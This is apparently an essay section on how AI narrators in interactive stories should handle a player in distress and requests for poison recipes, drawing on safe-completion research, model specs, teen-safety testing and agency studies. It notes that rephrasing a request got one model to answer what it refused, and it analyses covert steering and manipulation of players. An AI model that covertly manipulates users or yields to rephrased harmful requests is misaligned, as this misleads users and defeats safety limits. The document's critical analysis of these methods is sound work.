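Such a check would noticeably slow a conversation if it needed another similar call to a language model, since each call took roughly ten seconds in Open-Theatre's tests without the memory system. A smaller model trained for this one task might be faster. The system could also run the full check only when a scene involves poisons, but it would first have to recognize such a scene, and it might miss a player who asks what grandmother used on the rats.

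## When the system should step outside the story

The system has to speak directly to a player who is in real distress, who is a child, or who just needs to know that a limit exists. Redirection can fail these players because it only changes the plot, and no event in the story can give them what they need. A request for the apothecary's recipe, however, may never need to stop the story, because a check on each reply can keep the recipe out of the text while the character goes on talking.

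### Three replies to the ferrywoman

The ferrywoman's player has already mentioned a night shift and upstairs neighbours that don't exist in the fantasy kingdom. Now the player writes that she has moored the boat, that she can't face another week of this, and that the river looks peaceful.

The narrator could continue in character. The old man she has just rowed across lingers on the jetty, says that he would notice, and asks what sort of week she has had. This leaves the subject open and lets a player who finds it easier to talk as the ferrywoman keep doing so. But the old man can comfort only the ferrywoman. He can't give her a phone number, and the player can't tell whether the system has understood anything. A narrator that skilfully matches the mood may also make the river sound inviting.

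The narrator could instead redirect within the story. For example, a bell rings on the far bank, where a midwife has to cross at once. This works well as plot because the ferrywoman is suddenly needed, but the player has just tried to say something and watched the subject change.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, covers this mistake. In conversations about mental health, the model should never "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI marks as wrong one sample reply that proposes another topic and another that tells a suicidal user that life has many great things in it. The midwife's bell is a fictional version of changing the topic, and a cheerful stranger at the ferry would be a fictional version of the reassurance.

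The third possibility is to speak plainly and offer help:

> I'm pausing the story. The night shift and the neighbours upstairs sound as if they might be yours, not the ferrywoman's. Is that right? If you're having thoughts of suicide, you can tell me, and I'll help you find someone to talk to now. In the United States, you can call or text 988 at any time. If this is only her story, we can go back to the jetty.

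The message includes the reason it was sent, so the player can correct a misreading. It also contains a direct question, help the player can use without replying, and a way back to the story. A novelist who is only writing a sad scene can return to it in less than a minute.

If the despair is the player's own, the system shouldn't just give them a hotline number. OpenAI also treats it as wrong for the model to say it isn't a therapist and pass on a hotline. It wants the model to help the person feel heard and explore what they are going through, and also to point them to further help. Some players may still prefer to talk as the ferrywoman. It seems reasonable to let them once the system has openly offered help, provided its replies now aim to help the player rather than advance the plot, though no experiment supports this.

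### How much evidence is enough

OpenAI's 2025 guidance applies when context "strongly suggests a credible risk", even if the user has not mentioned suicide. In one of its examples, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. Each detail would mean little alone. Similarly, many good stories contain a character who thinks nobody would miss her, and a mention of a night shift is not worrying by itself. But when both appear alongside details that don't belong in the kingdom, they suggest that the player may be talking about their own life.

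In another example from the same document, a user on a video call walks away from a lit stove. The model should say nothing at first, but speak up when dark smoke rises from the pan. A narrator that breaks character at every sad line warns too early. But despair can be much harder to see than smoke, so a narrator that waits for an equally clear sign would often wait too long.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Of 1,000 players who write a despairing character, say that 10 are in danger themselves. A detector that recognizes nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would interrupt about 59 people, and about 50 of those would be fine. This doesn't mean the system should keep quiet. If missing someone in danger is 99 times as bad as interrupting a writer, the system should speak whenever the chance of danger, p, satisfies

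99p > 1 − p, or p > 1%

In this example, an interrupted player has about a 15% chance of being in danger, far above that threshold. But roughly 85% of interruptions reach people who are only writing, so the designer should word the message with them in mind. Asking a question and offering a way back to the story suits both groups, while neither is well served by a locked conversation and a hotline number.

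False alarms also do more harm when repeated. A writer whom the system interrupts three times in an evening will learn to keep characters cheerful, and a player who needed to talk may learn to do the same. When a player answers that this is only the ferrywoman speaking, the system should normally believe them, continue the story and wait for new evidence before asking again.

### Between full compliance and flat refusal

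The apothecary's case offers a wider range of replies, because withholding the recipe still leaves plenty to give the player.

| Reply | What the player gets | Does the player know about the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | A working method | There is no limit |
| General answer | She says that the poison was bitter and acted slowly | Perhaps |
| Redirection | She opens her register of people who ask about poisons | Perhaps not |
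| Redirection with a note | The same scene, plus a line from the narrator that this story never gives working methods | Yes |
| Refusal with alternatives | An offer to write her confession or the doctor's findings instead | Yes |
| Flat refusal | Nothing | Yes, but not how far it extends |

A note telling the player that the puzzle has no solution is most useful to someone who would otherwise keep trying. A novelist might spend an hour bribing the apprentice, breaking into the shop and searching for a notebook, because every obstacle looks like part of the puzzle. One line from the narrator would save that hour and let the novelist ask a toxicologist instead. The note needn't appear the first time a player asks, when the question may be idle, but it should appear by the third attempt.

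OpenAI has trained its models to use more of this range. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier training taught models to either answer or refuse a request, which made the result depend on phrasing. Two of their prompts request the same figures for igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one. Players who type freely in an interactive story can keep rephrasing a request in the same way.

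Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general information without operational details, and declining with a short reason and some alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which other models score its replies for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), each from 0 to 1. The reward is

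r = h × s

A reply can help users directly, by doing what they asked, or indirectly, by supporting their underlying goals with alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

In the village story, the full recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the scene with the register 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The scene gets the highest reward of the three, and a good drama manager would choose it too. But a reply that names the plant and hints at the dose might get even more, 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Multiplying the scores removes the reward for a severe violation, but greater helpfulness can still make up for a mild one. The reward also only shapes the model's habits during training, so a story with a firm limit would still need a separate check on each reply before the player reads it.

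Stated intentions still matter when a user clearly intends harm. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model courteously refuses to give such a user even general information that it could give to others. If the person playing the detective steps out of the story to say that they want to poison a real neighbour, the system should end the scene.

### What the tests of safe completions found

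Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, collected four replies per prompt from each model, and had a reasoning model grade them. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. In the matched pair, the new training improved safety when intent was unclear and made little difference otherwise, except that safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

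On malicious prompts, the matched model's safe replies also became more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal gets the lowest score by definition.

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

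The team also had three to five reviewers compare two anonymous replies side by side for 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The reviewers rated the safety of each reply and chose the more helpful one, with ties allowed.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Replies chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
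| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers also generally preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the reviewers didn't see its safety policy, which makes their agreement with the automatic grader more convincing.

The result supports offering players another route when the system withholds something, but it is much weaker evidence about how to do so in a story. The reviewers were reading other people's requests, so nobody had refused them anything or interrupted a scene they cared about. The wider set of prompts covered wrongdoing, erotica, hate and private information, but not role-play or distress. We don't yet know whether players would rather hear about a limit from the apothecary or from the narrator.

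Some later work still uses refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. This would interrupt a story somewhat, but the player wouldn't mistake a firm limit for a puzzle to solve.

### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and show care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

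Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The system makes this sort of decision when it redirects the story by having the apothecary respond to the detective's wish to catch a killer and ignore the request for a recipe. That is easier to defend if the player can see what happened and object. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have missed and help them reflect, without treating its prediction of their eventual choice as a choice they have made. For the ferrywoman's player, this favors asking over acting on a guess.

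Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The ferrywoman is a difficult case because faithfulness to the player's intent may be a reason to stay in character, while care and honesty are reasons to step out.

The order of authority among instructions, which Mowshowitz reports is essentially unchanged, helps determine whether a player or an app's developer can order the narrator never to break character. In the 2025 version, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. Users and developers can also explicitly override the guidance on mental health conversations. But they can't override the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, which includes the instruction to respond supportively to indirect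 signs of danger. An order to always stay in character could therefore hold through scenes with murder, grief or an unhappy ferrywoman, but not once there were strong signs that the player was at risk.

In that version, OpenAI also restricted when a model can limit its answers without telling the user. If a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give kilometres. Giving only the kilometres counts as misleading, although OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that are explicitly confidential. By this standard, the apothecary's story about her late father seems acceptable as fiction. But if the player steps out of the story and asks whether the system is withholding the method, the answer is no longer part of the fiction, so the narrator should say yes.

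Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, whatever an app's operator instructs, so that they can look elsewhere, even if it can't explain why. It should also refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but both approaches count against redirecting users without ever telling them they have reached a limit.

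### Younger players

A child may not recognize where a game ends, and may be less able than an adult to leave it. OpenAI asks its models to take extra care when conversations with teenagers involve self-harm, romantic or sexualized role-play, or requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. It also wants them to set clear expectations, which they can't do by covertly redirecting the story.

The rules for under-18s are also stricter about fiction. The model "should not enable first-person sexual or violent roleplay", even if it isn't graphic. A 15-year-old playing a detective could presumably question the apothecary but not stab her. Telling the player about this limit at the start would be fairer than making every attack fail.

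The quotation comes from the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the testing arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. The institute updated the assessment on October 7, 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features and safeguards that OpenAI launched on August 18 for accounts it knows or believes to belong to people aged 13 to 17. The institute had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so after the launch it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. It rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it until it was safe.

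After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals testers considered warranted. It also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms the institute treats as red lines. More than a dozen new parent-linked accounts produced no alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts. Testers who registered as adults and then said they were 13 never got the teen version, even when ChatGPT acknowledged their age.

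But ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play. This fits the difference between the apothecary and the ferrywoman, since a system can recognize forbidden content in the text but has to infer a player's state of mind. If ChatGPT misses signs of a crisis in ordinary conversation, it will probably miss even more when the player is speaking as someone else.

The test didn't focus on long interactive stories, and comparing results before and after the launch can't separate the effects of the teen features from those of other changes to ChatGPT. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. OpenAI had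 promised "stronger built-in safety protections" at the launch. Constantin reports that when OpenAI published the revised Model Spec in late October, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, took a more drastic step in November 2025. After lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 and introduced Stories, in which they pick characters and a genre, then make choices as the plot unfolds. This restores much of the safety of a gamebook, because a player who picks from options can't type a request for a recipe. But it also removes the free text in which the ferrywoman's player mentioned the night shift, so a teenager in the same position would have less chance to reveal that something was wrong.

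### Letting the player stop the scene

Tabletop role-playing groups have ways of stepping outside a story. The best known is the X-card, created by the game designer John Stavropoulos. The group puts a card marked with an X on the table, and anyone can tap it, without explaining why, to remove whatever has just happened from the story.

Many groups also agree on limits before they begin, using two terms from the designer Ron Edwards. A line is something that will not appear in the game at all, and a veil is something that can happen but only out of view, as when a film cuts away from a bedroom door. In the miller's murder, any method that would work in real life could be a line, and the apothecary's hour-long confession could be a veil.

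An AI narrator could easily borrow these tools. Before the story starts, it could list its fixed limits and ask the player for theirs. A stop button could stay on screen throughout, and the player could press it to remove the last passage without giving a reason. Unlike a detector, the button doesn't rely on a guess about the player's state of mind.

However, the X-card only protects players from content they don't want, so it does nothing about a recipe that a player does want. It also relies on someone to tap it. At a table, a friend may notice that a player has gone quiet and stop the game for them. The ferrywoman's player is alone with the narrator and may not press anything, so the narrator needs to be able to pause the story too. If the two have agreed at the start that either can do this, the message on the jetty will feel less like an accusation and more like a move the player already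 knows.

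## What players notice and how free they feel

A stop button gives a player real power over a story but may not make the player feel freer, and players can feel free in a story that goes the same way whatever they decide. Researchers have mostly studied this gap between agency and perceived agency with questionnaires, using short interactive stories in which nothing dangerous was at stake. Their results suggest which redirections players will accept, but accepting a redirection doesn't prove that a player still has any agency.

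### A linear story that acknowledges choices

In the detective game *L.A. Noire*, characters respond to the player's choices, but the choices don't affect the outcome. In *Achieving the Illusion of Agency* (2012), Fendt, Harrison and colleagues tested whether such acknowledgement is enough to make players feel in control. They wrote a text adventure about a monster slayer searching for the king's missing crown. It has six decisions with two options each. In two of them, the options lead to different events.

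After a week, the team turned the path most players had followed into two linear stories. In the first, every option had its own description. A player who took the crossbow oiled its gears, and one who took the sword read about the blacksmith who made it, but the same event followed either choice. In the second, the feedback was minimal, and either weapon produced the line "You grab your weapon and head out."

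The analysis covered 52 players of the branching story who had followed the chosen path, 54 players of the linear story with feedback and 44 players of the linear story with minimal feedback. They rated their agreement with five statements about agency on a five-point scale. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two stories felt the same. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

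| Statement (shortened) | Branching vs. linear with feedback | Linear with feedback vs. minimal feedback | Branching vs. minimal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| My actions were meaningful | 0.141 | 0.160 | 0.015 |
| My actions were important to the story's progress | 0.223 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| I could see the results of my actions | 0.123 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| Other choices would have changed the story | 0.030 | 0.153 | 0.003 |
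| I controlled what I wanted to control | 0.084 | 0.254 | 0.032 |

Players' responses to four of the five statements did not differ significantly between the branching story and the linear one with feedback. Fendt and colleagues concluded that acknowledgement preserves most of the player's sense of agency.

A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality. With about 50 people in each group, a test like this would detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation only about one time in four. All five results appear to lean toward the branching story. To show that the stories felt equally free, the team would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data ruled out a difference that large.

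The second prediction, that players would feel more agency with feedback than with minimal feedback, mostly failed, because only one of the five statements showed a significant difference. But a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two versions were equal. If it did, the linear story with feedback would be roughly equal to both of the other versions, yet those two differ from each other on every statement. The feedback probably helped somewhat, but the study was too small to measure how much.

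The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the stories. Women made up 62% of the branching group but only 13% of the group that played the linear story with feedback. Everyone knew they were playing a choose-your-own-adventure, a genre whose name implies that choices matter.

Players best distinguished branching from linear stories on the one statement with a factual answer, that other choices would have changed the story. They agreed with it more when it was true, although they had seen only one path. They may have picked this up from a later reminder, since the end of the branching story mentioned the journey back from the forest, while the linear stories never returned to an earlier choice. This suggests that a good redirection would have the apothecary write the detective's name in her register of people who ask about poisons, and have the constable bring it up the next day.

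### Choices that seem to lead somewhere different

In all three versions, players rated Stump Junkman's decisions about where to go, how to attack a troll and whether to free an orc as more meaningful than those about which weapon to choose, how to get past an obstacle and how to heal. *Foreseeing Meaningful Choices* (Cardona-Rivera, Robertson and colleagues, 2014) proposed that a choice feels meaningful when the player expects its options to lead to different situations. It compared situations by place, time, the character's goal and the characters involved.

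Nine judges compared the options in a new story. Most saw no difference on any of these four points between taking a spellbook and taking a gun, but several between nursing a wounded guard and chasing an intruder with him. Then 88 people played the story and rated each choice on statements such as "The consequences of this choice were clearly visible." The median player agreed with every statement for the three choices whose options led to different situations, and rated the other three choices the same or lower.

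The idea is plausible, but the statistics overstate the support for it. The team tested whether the ratings followed a particular order across the six choices, but chose that order after seeing the ratings. Even then, one of the five statements failed the test, and another passed only after the team dropped two choices that the statement didn't suit. Players also rated their choices after finishing the story, when they already knew how those choices had turned out.

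Cardona-Rivera and colleagues suggest that a manager loses little by intervening at a choice that gives players little sense of agency. This is a reason to withhold the recipe by leaving out a detail rather than by closing off a scene. Whether the narrator quotes the apothecary's confession or summarizes it, the detective is in the same shop with the same person, trying to solve the same murder, but locking the shop would change all of that. A player who came for the recipe will still notice that it is missing, but most players will lose nothing they expected to find.

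### Wanting what happens next

Psychologists have found that people judge how much control they have partly by whether they like the result. Thue, Bulitko and colleagues (2011), in *A Computational Model of Perceived Agency in Video Games*, used this to select scenes. Their system, PaSSAGE-2, watches how someone plays and scores their taste for five styles, such as fighting or acting in character. Authors label each course of action in a scene with how well it suits each style. A scene's desirability is the score of its best course of action:

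desirability = max over actions of (player's tastes · action's labels)

The dot means that the system multiplies each taste by the matching label and adds up the results. Each possible event contains two or more scenes, and an earlier decision by the player determines which one is available. The manager compares the available scene, e⁺, with the average of those that the decision ruled out, e⁻:

value of event = desirability(e⁺) + α × [desirability(e⁺) − average desirability(e⁻)]

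The weight α is higher when players are likely to realize what they would otherwise have got. Suppose the detective scores 8 for acting in character and 1 for fighting, and was kind to the apprentice earlier. At the inn, that kindness leads to a long talk with him (24) instead of a brawl (4). At the mill, it leads to a tense search (26) instead of supper with the miller's daughter (32). If α is 0.5, the inn scores 24 + 0.5 × 20 = 34 and the mill scores 26 − 0.5 × 6 = 23. The manager picks the inn, although its scene is slightly less appealing, because the detective can see that being kind led to a better scene.

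In the experiment, 141 students played a 45-minute fantasy story. Every key decision ruled out half the scenes in a later part, whichever events a player saw, so all players had the same amount of agency. PaSSAGE-2 picked the events for one group, and each player in the other group got the sequence an earlier player had received. After the team removed five outliers, average perceived agency was 4.05 out of 5 in the first group and 3.89 in the second, a difference that was not significant (p ≈ 0.25).

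Fifteen players in the second group happened to receive the events that the system would have chosen for them. When Thue and colleagues regrouped all the players by whether they had received their recommended events, the average was 4.07 for those who had and 3.78 for those who had not (p ≈ 0.04). The team had planned this comparison, but it is weaker evidence because the groups were no longer purely random. Players with common tastes, for example, may have been more likely to get a story that suited them. Thue and colleagues found no effect on how much fun players had in either comparison.

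This makes redirection hardest with the player who most wants the recipe. Acknowledging the request won't make the player happy to be refused, but the next scene can offer something else the player wants, such as the killer's name. It also means a high rating may partly reflect satisfaction, so a system that gave players pleasant scenes but took most decisions away from them could still score well.

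### Believing that an action matters

Players' expectations can change how free they feel even if the game stays the same. Roth and Vermeulen (2012), in *Real Story Interaction*, had 46 people play *Dinner Date*. The introduction led one group to believe that their actions would influence characters and events along the way, and the other that they could affect how the story turned out. The second group reported more autonomy, flow and curiosity, but no more enjoyment. A designer could therefore raise players' ratings of their own agency by promising a freedom that the story doesn't provide.

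Card tricks show how strong such a belief can be. In Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), *The apparent action causation*, participants cut a deck wherever they liked. The experimenter laid the bottom half across the top half, paused, then lifted it off and told them to take "their" card. In the forced version, this was the deck's original top card, so the cut made no difference. Only two of the 30 people in this group realized this, and the group felt about as much control over the card as the 30 people who had cut to theirs.

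Unlike Fendt and colleagues, Pailhès and Kuhn measured the evidence that forced and real choices feel the same. Their data were 3.8 times as likely if the two felt the same as if they felt different. This is only moderate support, and the plausible range still included differences of almost half a standard deviation in either direction. Average felt control was also just 47 out of 100, so people didn't feel very much in control overall.

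Removing distraction and delay had no noticeable effect, although magicians had told the researchers that the trick depends on both. The unusual handling of the cards mattered more. In a further experiment, the cards had numbers on their backs, so anyone paying attention could follow them. Five of 30 people saw through the usual procedure, compared with 14 of 30 when the experimenter skipped crossing the two halves. Those who understood the trick felt less in control than those who didn't.

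Similarly, redirection that depends on an illusion works less well once the player sees through it, and a story gives them far more chances to do so than a single card trick. The participants in the card trick also had no reason to care which card they got, whereas a player whose detective asks for a recipe knows what should be on the page and will notice if it is missing.

Having a choice doesn't create this illusion by itself. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments in which 10,825 participants chose between equivalent options, like lottery tickets with equal chances of winning. Choosing rarely made them feel more likely to get the result they wanted. When it did, some of them had already believed the options differed.

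These findings are compatible, because people who cut a deck have good reason to think the cut determines their card, while people who pick one of two identical tickets don't. The player has to see a believable link between what they do and what happens, so a manager can't make up for a withheld recipe by adding trivial choices, such as which chair to sit in at the shop.

### Watching agency rise and fall

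A questionnaire at the end of a story can miss a moment when the player felt trapped and then recovered. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, one student played an adventurer, another controlled the rest of the world, and both rated two statements as they played. The prompts appeared when control passed to the other person, at most once a minute, and again at the end. One statement measured agency: "I feel free to make meaningful choices that will influence this story." The other was that every action was important and fitted into the narrative, which the team used to measure story structure.

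The 25 students produced 30 sessions with usable ratings. Final ratings of agency and structure had a correlation of 0.85 among adventurers and 0.86 among game masters, where 1 means that the two ratings rank the sessions identically. Ratings during play were almost as closely related. This suggests that players don't experience structure and freedom as opposites, even if authors have to trade one against the other when they build a system.

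This result doesn't show that adding structure would make players feel freer. Each student rated structure and freedom at the same time, so a good mood or a habit of giving high ratings would raise both scores. Players who felt free may also have worked harder to make the story coherent. The two partners' agency ratings had a correlation of only 0.14, which could easily be due to chance, so a game master's sense of control over the story was a poor predictor of how the adventurer felt.

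Players often regained a sense of agency when they found another way forward, but not from having power over the world. One player's adventurer killed every other character, collected every item and became monarch, yet the player gave the lowest possible agency rating at the end. The same player had felt free at two earlier moments, while holding a key or a sword that could help with the original quest. In another session, a player who was able to take only one action, a journey, still gave a positive rating.

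Expectations seem to have mattered too. Agency fell in two sessions after the adventurer drank an invisibility potion that turned out to contain poison, but not in two others where the adventurer ate poisoned food. With so few cases, this is only a hint, but it may apply to the apothecary too. If she has been secretive about her work since the first scene, her silence about doses is less likely to feel like a rule the system has just invented.

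### When players notice a push

People can sense steering without knowing its purpose. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for about a month with an AI companion called Day. The researchers hid Day's conversational goals and got mixed reactions when they revealed them. In some periods, Day kept digging into a topic, which sometimes made people feel "pushed". In others, it jumped between topics, and people felt it was deliberately taking over. One participant said it had "railroaded the conversation into different paths."

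Participants took back control in different ways. One answered Day's questions with her own, another insisted on choosing the topics, and a third ended a session after ten messages. These were conversations rather than stories, and the evidence comes from interviews. Still, the evidence suggests that an apothecary who abruptly changes the subject may draw more attention to the steering than one who answers the question in her own way.

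An AI narrator also makes it harder for players to learn what they can do. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) describes "fluctuating agency", in which a player's influence varies with what the language model generates. In a conventional game, players can repeat an action until they understand the rule behind it, but with a language model the same action may work once and fail the next time. If the apothecary sometimes reveals a little more when the detective rephrases the question, players have reason to keep trying, whereas they could at least learn a limit that always held.

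There is little evidence on how tightly to constrain an AI narrator. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) summarizes a study of a detective game in which players spoke to the characters. First-play ratings did not differ reliably between strict and loose instructions to the model, but with only ten participants, the study could have missed even a large effect.

Players may also notice an inconsistency without minding it. Robertson and colleagues found that readers slowed down when an outcome broke the story's rules, but they also point to *Antichamber*, a game whose main attraction is that its spaces defy ordinary geometry. They also cite research in which people overlooked changes to a game's difficulty or to a virtual room.

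### What the questionnaires miss

Most of these studies asked players to agree or disagree with statements about their influence. Players can honestly agree even if the system has taken important choices away from them.

| Statement | Study | A player could agree even if |
|---|---|---|
| "I was able to see the results of my actions" | Fendt and colleagues | every result led to the same next scene |
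| "My inputs had considerable impact on the events in the story" | Thue and colleagues | the events they affected were trivial |
| "My decision here clearly influenced how the story went on" | Cardona-Rivera and colleagues | the only influence was on a line of dialogue |
| "I feel free to make meaningful choices that will influence this story" | Fisher and colleagues | the system had hidden the option they would have preferred |

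None of these statements covers whether players tried to do something and couldn't, whether they knew why, or whether they thought the limit was fair. Fendt and colleagues came closest by asking players about their control over the things they wanted to control. But that question wouldn't distinguish a detective who wanted the recipe from one who wanted to question the innkeeper, and only the second has a good reason to complain.

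The 2014 persuasion study by Roberts and Isbell has the same limitation, because players can feel that a decision is their own even when the system has influenced it.

Clerc and colleagues counted how many of the player's proposed actions the manager accepted. This measure doesn't rely on players' feelings, but it also doesn't show whether those actions matter. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026) treats a similar count as a measure of players' freedom to do whatever they want at any time, not of Murray's power to take meaningful action.

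Designers can't simply judge for themselves how free players feel. In *Elsewise* (2026), people who had written stories for a language model rated the agency their stories offered, and some said they had judged it against the plots they intended. A player who hasn't seen those plots may value different actions. For example, an author may think that four ways to expose the killer give players plenty of freedom, but a player may want to protect him.

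### Redirections that leave players feeling free

The best-supported advice is to give the player another way forward, preferably toward something they already want. Fisher and colleagues' sessions and Thue and colleagues' experiment both suggest this, though neither isolated the effect of redirection. A visible result probably helps too, especially if the story refers to it again later. The system should avoid contradicting what the player has already seen. If it has to withhold something, leaving out a detail will probably reduce the player's sense of agency less than closing off a place or a character.

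If the detective asks the village apothecary about her measures, she might say that she never discusses them, as she has told every customer since the first scene. She then mentions that one customer asked her the same question a week before the miller died. The detective can follow or confront that customer, and the constable later remarks on how the detective found him. The apothecary still hasn't revealed her measures, but the player's question has given the detective a lead.

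Nobody in these experiments wanted dangerous information, so the results don't show how a player who did would react to being redirected. The features that protect perceived agency could make players feel free even in a story where every lead ended with the same arrest. Players have actual agency only if the detective's decision about the customer changes something that matters, such as who goes to prison.

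In the ferrywoman's case, perceived agency is a poor guide to whether the system has done well. A player in despair might say they felt completely free, their choices mattered and the river scene was exactly what they wanted, yet still need help.

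## Where steering becomes manipulation

Players can feel free while a system manipulates them, and drama managers have mostly been designed to preserve that feeling. Roberts and Isbell list invisibility among their ten desirable qualities of a drama manager, meaning that it "should not appear overly manipulative to the player." Because this standard concerns only appearances, a manager that misled players without their noticing would fully meet it, while one that used a guard to openly bar the library door might fail it despite misleading nobody. When they rate search-based managers on invisibility, they say only that the result will depend on how a game carries out each action. They don't ask whether an action wrongs players who fail to notice it.

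Players' own reports can't settle whether steering was manipulative, because people often misjudge what caused their actions. Madary (2022), in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction*, describes an experiment in which two people used a board attached to a computer mouse to move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One of them secretly worked for the researchers. The other heard words through headphones, and if they heard "swan" just before the secret helper stopped the cursor on a swan, they tended to report having meant to stop there. Players who say that nobody pushed them may also be sincere but wrong. To judge a manager, we need a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on how players feel.

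### Secrecy, reason and trickery

Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The words "couldn't easily" matter for stories, because players absorbed in a scene miss many things they would see at once if they stopped to look.

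This definition fits drama managers well but leaves out some familiar cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulation. Defenders can reply that someone who notices the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so it must be a different wrong. Other philosophers require the intention behind the influence to be hidden, rather than the influence itself, but a teenager who nags for a phone hides neither.

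Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow, because it leaves out guilt trips, which give people plenty to deliberate about. It becomes too broad if it covers every influence that isn't strictly rational, since dressing well for an interview would then count. In more recent versions, the test is whether the influence makes people worse at responding to the reasons they have. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators use their targets' reasoning for their own ends rather than switching it off.

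In Robert Noggle's more specific account, from 1996, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these standards, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. Noggle uses the manipulator's own standards, so people who pass on a falsehood they sincerely believe aren't manipulating anyone. Others who accept the general approach prefer an objective standard.

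Noggle's early account also has trouble explaining manipulation by open pressure, because a nagging child can manipulate a parent without giving them any false belief or unsuitable feeling. Some philosophers therefore accept that manipulation comes in two kinds, trickery and pressure, even though they can't say what the two have in common.

### Five ways to steer the detective

The accounts agree about some methods of steering but not others. Each row of the table gives one way to keep the village mystery's detective away from the poison recipe.

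| Technique | Hidden? | Does it impair reasoning? | Does it aim at a faulty belief, desire or emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible consequence: the apothecary writes the detective's name in her register | No | No | No, if the constable may really read it |
| Hint: a lamp goes on in the healer's window | The lamp is visible but its purpose isn't | No, if the healer knows something | Only if the lead is worthless |
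| Unseen rewriting: the formula book vanishes before the detective looks | Yes | No | Debatable |
| Unattractive option: "Pester the poor woman about her pots, like a crank" | The line is visible but the reason for choosing it isn't | Yes | Yes, unwarranted embarrassment |
| False choice: two roads lead to the same scene | Yes | No | Yes, the belief that the choice matters |

The register is the easiest to defend because the player sees what has happened, can work out why the apothecary did it, and can decide whether to keep asking. But the player may take it for an ordinary plot twist, when the system is also using it to protect people outside the story. Anyone who thinks manipulation means hiding one's intentions will object to that. A line from the narrator about the limit would answer the objection.

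Whether a hint is acceptable depends on whether it is true. If the healer saw the killer, the lamp draws the player's attention to something that deserves it. If she knows nothing and the manager lit the lamp only to get the detective out of the shop, it draws the player's attention to the wrong place, a failure on Noggle's list.

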